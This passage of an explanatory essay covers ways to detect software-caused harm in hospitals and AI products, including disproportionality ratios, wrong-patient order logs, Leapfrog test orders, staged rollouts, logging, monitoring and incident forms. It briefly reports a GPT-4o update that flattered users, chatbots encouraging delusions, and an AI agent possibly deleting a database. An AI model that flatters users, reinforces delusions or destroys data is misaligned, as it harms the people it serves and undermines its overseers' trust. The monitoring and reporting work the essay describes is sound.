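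These are good results for such a simple calculation, but they are for drugs. EMA also tested the method only on side effects that people eventually recognised, so the test can't show how well the method finds problems that people never recognise.

The ratio can also mislead because it compares shares of reports, not rates of harm. If the pump's maker fixes a bad battery and the total falls from 400 reports to 100, the same 40 software reports rise from 10% to 40% of the total. The ratio rises from 5 to 20 although the software is no worse. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) note in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that checking thousands of combinations of products and problems separately can also produce many false signals. Newer methods try to control this.

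### Orders that doctors cancel and re-enter

A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient often notices within minutes, cancels the order and enters it for the right one. Few would file an incident report, but the hospital's computer records every step. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) used these records to count the mistakes, with a program that searched for orders a clinician cancelled within 10 minutes and then, within another 10 minutes, entered for a different patient.

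To check the method, the researchers phoned clinicians soon after the program flagged their orders. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. The researchers then estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, about 14 a day.

A randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions also used the logs to test two changes to the software. Some clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity before ordering, some had to re-enter it, and the rest used the system as before. Confirming reduced the odds of a flagged event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and re-entering reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%).

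Interviews suggested a different cause. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports that interruptions accounted for 81% of the wrong-patient orders and clicking on a neighbouring name in a list for only 11%. On a form with room for one cause, the entry would therefore usually have been "interruption". But the trial shows that a different design would have prevented many of the same mistakes. If busy doctors can realistically be asked to take the extra step, those mistakes count as software-caused under the definition used here, even though the software worked as intended and hardly anyone would have blamed it.

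Researchers can also use logs to test whether a plausible fix works. In Ndabu and colleagues' study, all the technologists wanted to limit doctors to one open patient chart at a time. *Effect of restriction of the number of concurrently open records* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one open chart or four. The one-chart limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. However, clinicians allowed four charts placed most of their orders with only one open, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

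The same method can detect other mistakes. In one large health system, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in a year and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. They re-entered 112,114 of the cancelled orders for the same patient with one detail changed, such as the dose or frequency. Some of these changes are harmless. Spector and colleagues point out that a change from 29 to 30 units of insulin may only reflect what was available, while a change from 3 to 30 is probably a mistake.

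A cluster of corrected doses could reveal a confusing dose box, but only if some users notice the errors it causes. The method misses every error that nobody catches in time, including those that reach patients. Spector and colleagues argue that near misses are useful for trials because they have the same causes as harmful errors and can be up to 100 times as common. That is reasonable for a slip that a doctor might or might not notice, but it doesn't help with a lost order, because the doctor sees nothing to cancel. Their program also leaves out orders that a computer created, so it would need changes to catch mistakes by an AI system that places orders itself.

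### Sending dangerous orders on purpose

Hospitals can also test whether their systems would stop a dangerous order. The Leapfrog Group, a US hospital safety organisation, runs a test in which staff enter made-up patients into the hospital's real system. A clinician then orders drugs that would harm these patients and records whether the system gives a warning or blocks the order. Most of the orders are based on real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes safe orders, so a hospital can't get a good score by having its system warn about everything.

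*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so in 2018 the systems still gave no proper warning for about a third of the dangerous orders. They caught 98% of the orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33% of the orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

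Much of the problem is in how hospitals set up the software. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial database of drug warnings with every warning switched on, then compared it with the same product in hospitals.

| Why the order was dangerous | Caught with all warnings on | Average in hospitals, 2018 |
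|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78% |
| Allergy | 100% | 97% |
| Wrong way of giving the drug | 50% | 95% |
| All types tested | 94% | 66% |

Hospitals scored from 24% to 100%. Which company made a hospital's health record system explained almost none of the variation, so a company that tested only its own copy would have missed most of the gaps.

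Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and the company has an interest in showing that its product works and that hospitals' settings are to blame. The hospitals may also have had good reasons to switch some warnings off, since doctors who see too many start to ignore them. The 94% score with every warning on isn't necessarily a realistic goal.

A missed warning in the test doesn't mean a patient would have been hurt, because a pharmacist might catch the order. But Classen and colleagues report that an earlier study found about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions at hospitals with scores 5% higher. Those hospitals may also be safer for other reasons, so the software probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

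Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024, so this kind of testing can be done on a large scale. It could also cover failures other than missing drug warnings. For example, VA could have placed a test order for each location on its new system's drop-down list and checked whether the clinic received it. That would have exposed the unknown queue before any patient missed an appointment. But someone has to think of a danger before they can test for it. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not cover flattery.

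### Searching patients' records for signs of harm

A computer can continuously count many of the triggers that chart reviewers look for, such as the use of an antidote or an abnormal test result. For example, a hospital could track how many patients on strong painkillers receive an antidote each week. If the number doubles after a pump update, staff can investigate the pump even if each nurse involved thought their own patient was unusually sensitive to the drug.

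To find omissions, the hospital can instead search for orders with no result, such as a scan that a doctor requested but nobody performed within 30 days. Some patients cancel or go elsewhere, so the hospital would need to compare the number of unfilled orders with the usual number. VA's deputy secretary asked for this comparison with the old system during the dispute over the unknown queue.

These searches still depend on the record. If a software fault keeps a doctor's request from being saved, there is no unfilled order to find. A rise in antidote use can have many causes, including a new group of patients or a change in prescribing, so staff can use it to decide where to look but still have to work out what went wrong.

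### Comparing the old version with the new one

The best way to separate the effect of a software update from everything else is to install the update in some wards or hospitals before others, preferably in random order. If the groups are large enough, they should differ only in the software. Everyone can still get the new version eventually.

Take the update that raised missed doses from 5.0% to 5.5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of doses they need in each group is approximately

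(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.055 × 0.945) / (0.055 − 0.05)² ≈ 31,000

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A hospital that gives 10,000 doses a week, split evenly between the two versions, would need just over six weeks. During that time the update would cause about 155 extra missed doses, half as many as if every ward had switched at once.

Smaller effects take much longer to detect. If the update raised missed doses only to 5.25%, each group would need about 122,000 doses, which would take the same hospital almost half a year. But if the update caused 50 cases a week of a mistake that staff normally make once a week, about 1,600 doses per group would be enough.

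The calculation treats every dose as independent, which is too optimistic when whole wards switch together. Some wards miss more doses than others because of their staff or patients. If each ward contributes 1,000 doses and just 0.1% of the variation is between wards, the number needed roughly doubles:

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.001 ≈ 2

Hospitals can find failures with less effort by using data they already collect. In a simulated trial of orders with the wrong frequency, Spector and colleagues cut the required sample from 129,720 to 61,472 by allowing more time between an order, its cancellation and its replacement. This caught more than twice as many events, while the share that were real errors fell only from 90% to 86%.

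A staged release won't reveal a fault that the old and new versions share, or a harm that nobody measures. OpenAI's trial of its flattering GPT-4o update, for example, measured whether users liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

### Recording what an AI system did

To compare versions of an AI system, investigators have to know which version each person used, and that can be difficult to reconstruct later. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorized AI devices for radiology had received software updates. If a patient's record names only the product, errors that began with one update will be mixed in with results from other versions.

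*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record each system's inputs, outputs, version and settings. It also proposes that they keep a dated, tamper-evident list of changes, including changes to safety filters and to the tools an AI agent can use. These records might not explain why a model gave a dangerous answer, but they would preserve the question and the answer. They could also show whether an engineer or an AI agent deleted a database.

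Companies already do some of this. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described monitoring their systems' outputs. The other five may do it without saying so, and the reviewers didn't check how well any of the monitoring worked.

The main objection is privacy, because a full log of a chatbot's conversations could contain medical problems, family secrets and suicidal thoughts. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes still work out who people are. Deleting conversations quickly reduces that risk, but it also destroys evidence of harms that take months to appear.

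A reasonable compromise would be to keep the version, settings and time of every use for years, since they reveal relatively little, and to keep the full text for a shorter period with strict limits on access. After the text was deleted, investigators could still compare versions, but they couldn't reconstruct a conversation unless the user had kept a copy.

### Checking predictions against later outcomes

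The most direct way to check a medical AI program is to compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

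Dolin and colleagues propose separate statistical tests for whether the data going into the program has changed and whether its performance has got worse. A hospital can test the data immediately, but a change may be harmless. For example, its patients may be older than before, but the program may work equally well on them. Measuring performance requires knowing the right answers, which can be slow and expensive to obtain, so Dolin and colleagues want tests that need as few of them as possible. Their position paper argues for this approach but doesn't report a trial showing that it protects patients.

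Missing answers can make a program look much better than it is. Suppose an AI program checks 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them, and doctors find cancer in 60 of those patients. Another 20 patients have cancers that the program missed. Only 5 of them return to the same hospital, while the others go elsewhere or haven't yet developed symptoms. The hospital would calculate that the program caught

60 / (60 + 5) ≈ 92%

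of the cancers, when it had really caught 60 of 80, or 75%. Waiting longer would bring in more of the missing cases, but the company might have replaced the program by then. The hospital could instead ask experts to recheck a random sample of unflagged scans. That would be faster but expensive, because only 20 of the 900 unflagged scans show a missed cancer, so a sample of 100 would contain about two.

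Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a hospital tests 100 measures of its software every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. It can expect five false alarms a week even if nothing is wrong, and staff may soon stop taking alarms seriously. If it accepted only a 0.1% chance, it would expect about five a year. But to detect the rise in missed doses from 5.0% to 5.5% with the same power, it would need about 68,000 doses per group instead of 31,000, so it would have to find more data or wait longer.

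Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitors evidently catch a lot, but a company that relied on them alone would have learned of many of these incidents later, or might have missed them. The study covered service incidents, and a harmful but fluent answer is probably harder for a monitor to detect than a service that stops responding.

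Even for medical AI, *From model failure to system harm* found no overall estimate of the rate of harm per use. The evidence comes from separate studies of reports, devices and hospitals, which can show how harm happens but not how often.

### Pooling users' complaints

Users can notice problems that no developer thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first published in June 2025) proposes a system that would collect complaints about a particular AI product and look for patterns. Users would describe a bad experience without having to explain its cause. An outside body, the developer or a hospital that uses the product could run the system, and would decide in advance what kind of pattern should lead to action.

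One of their examples is an AI scribe, a program that writes notes from doctors' appointments. A doctor who corrects one wrong drug schedule may consider it unimportant. If many doctors report similar corrections, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the company that the scribe makes mistakes with drugs that patients take at set times.

The closest existing model is the US reporting system for vaccines, which looks for side effects that are reported unusually often. Doctors noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination from individual cases, and researchers later used the reports to show that the risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that checking the reports by age and sex from the start might have revealed this sooner.

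Collecting complaints isn't enough if nobody looks at them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company involved, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted.

Users sometimes expose failures informally on social media, as they did when GPT-4o became too flattering. But Dai and colleagues point out that this fault was funny, was easy to demonstrate and affected almost everyone. A fault that leads software to give bad advice to a few hundred people with a rare illness is unlikely to go viral.

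A formal reporting system would still miss users who don't realise anything is wrong. Someone who likes being flattered won't complain, and someone whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may be especially unlikely to report it. Dai and colleagues suggest that family members could file reports too. Some groups will also complain more readily than others, so more reports from one group could reflect more harm or just more reporting.

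*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommends adverse event reporting for AI after its release. But according to Dai and colleagues, public systems that pool users' reports in this way are not yet in mainstream use for AI.

### What an incident form should ask

Better forms could also reduce misattribution. Sidhu and colleagues published a draft form for AI incidents in July 2026. It first asks what the system did or failed to do, and tells the reporter to leave out causes. This is sensible because an investigator can later reinterpret a description like "the box changed from milligrams to milligrams per kilogram", but can do little with "user error".

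The form requires the model's name, version and intended use. It also has fields for how people were actually using the system, how independently it was acting, what other systems it was connected to, and any known limitations. If several systems contributed, the reporter can describe each one.

The reporter can tick as many suspected causes as apply. The choices include problems with the data, model or system, the setting in which people used it, user behaviour, the organisation, and "unknown". Someone reporting the overdose could tick both "user behaviour" and "system issue", so the record would keep the dose box as a possible cause alongside the nurse's mistake. Follow-up reports share an identification number with the first one, so an investigator can correct the cause later.

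The draft form requires people to give the model's version, but a patient or nurse often can't tell which version they were using. People can mark dates and the number of users affected as "known", "estimated" or "unknown", but not the version. It would be better to let them leave the version blank and have the company fill it in from its logs. The form also doesn't ask directly whether the system had changed recently, though the answer would help connect a report to an update.

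Sidhu and colleagues describe the form as a starting point and do not report testing it. Researchers could test it by giving nurses, engineers and patients the same incidents with known causes, and having half the participants use this form and half use an ordinary one. They could then compare how many of the real causes each group identified, and how often each blamed software that was not at fault.
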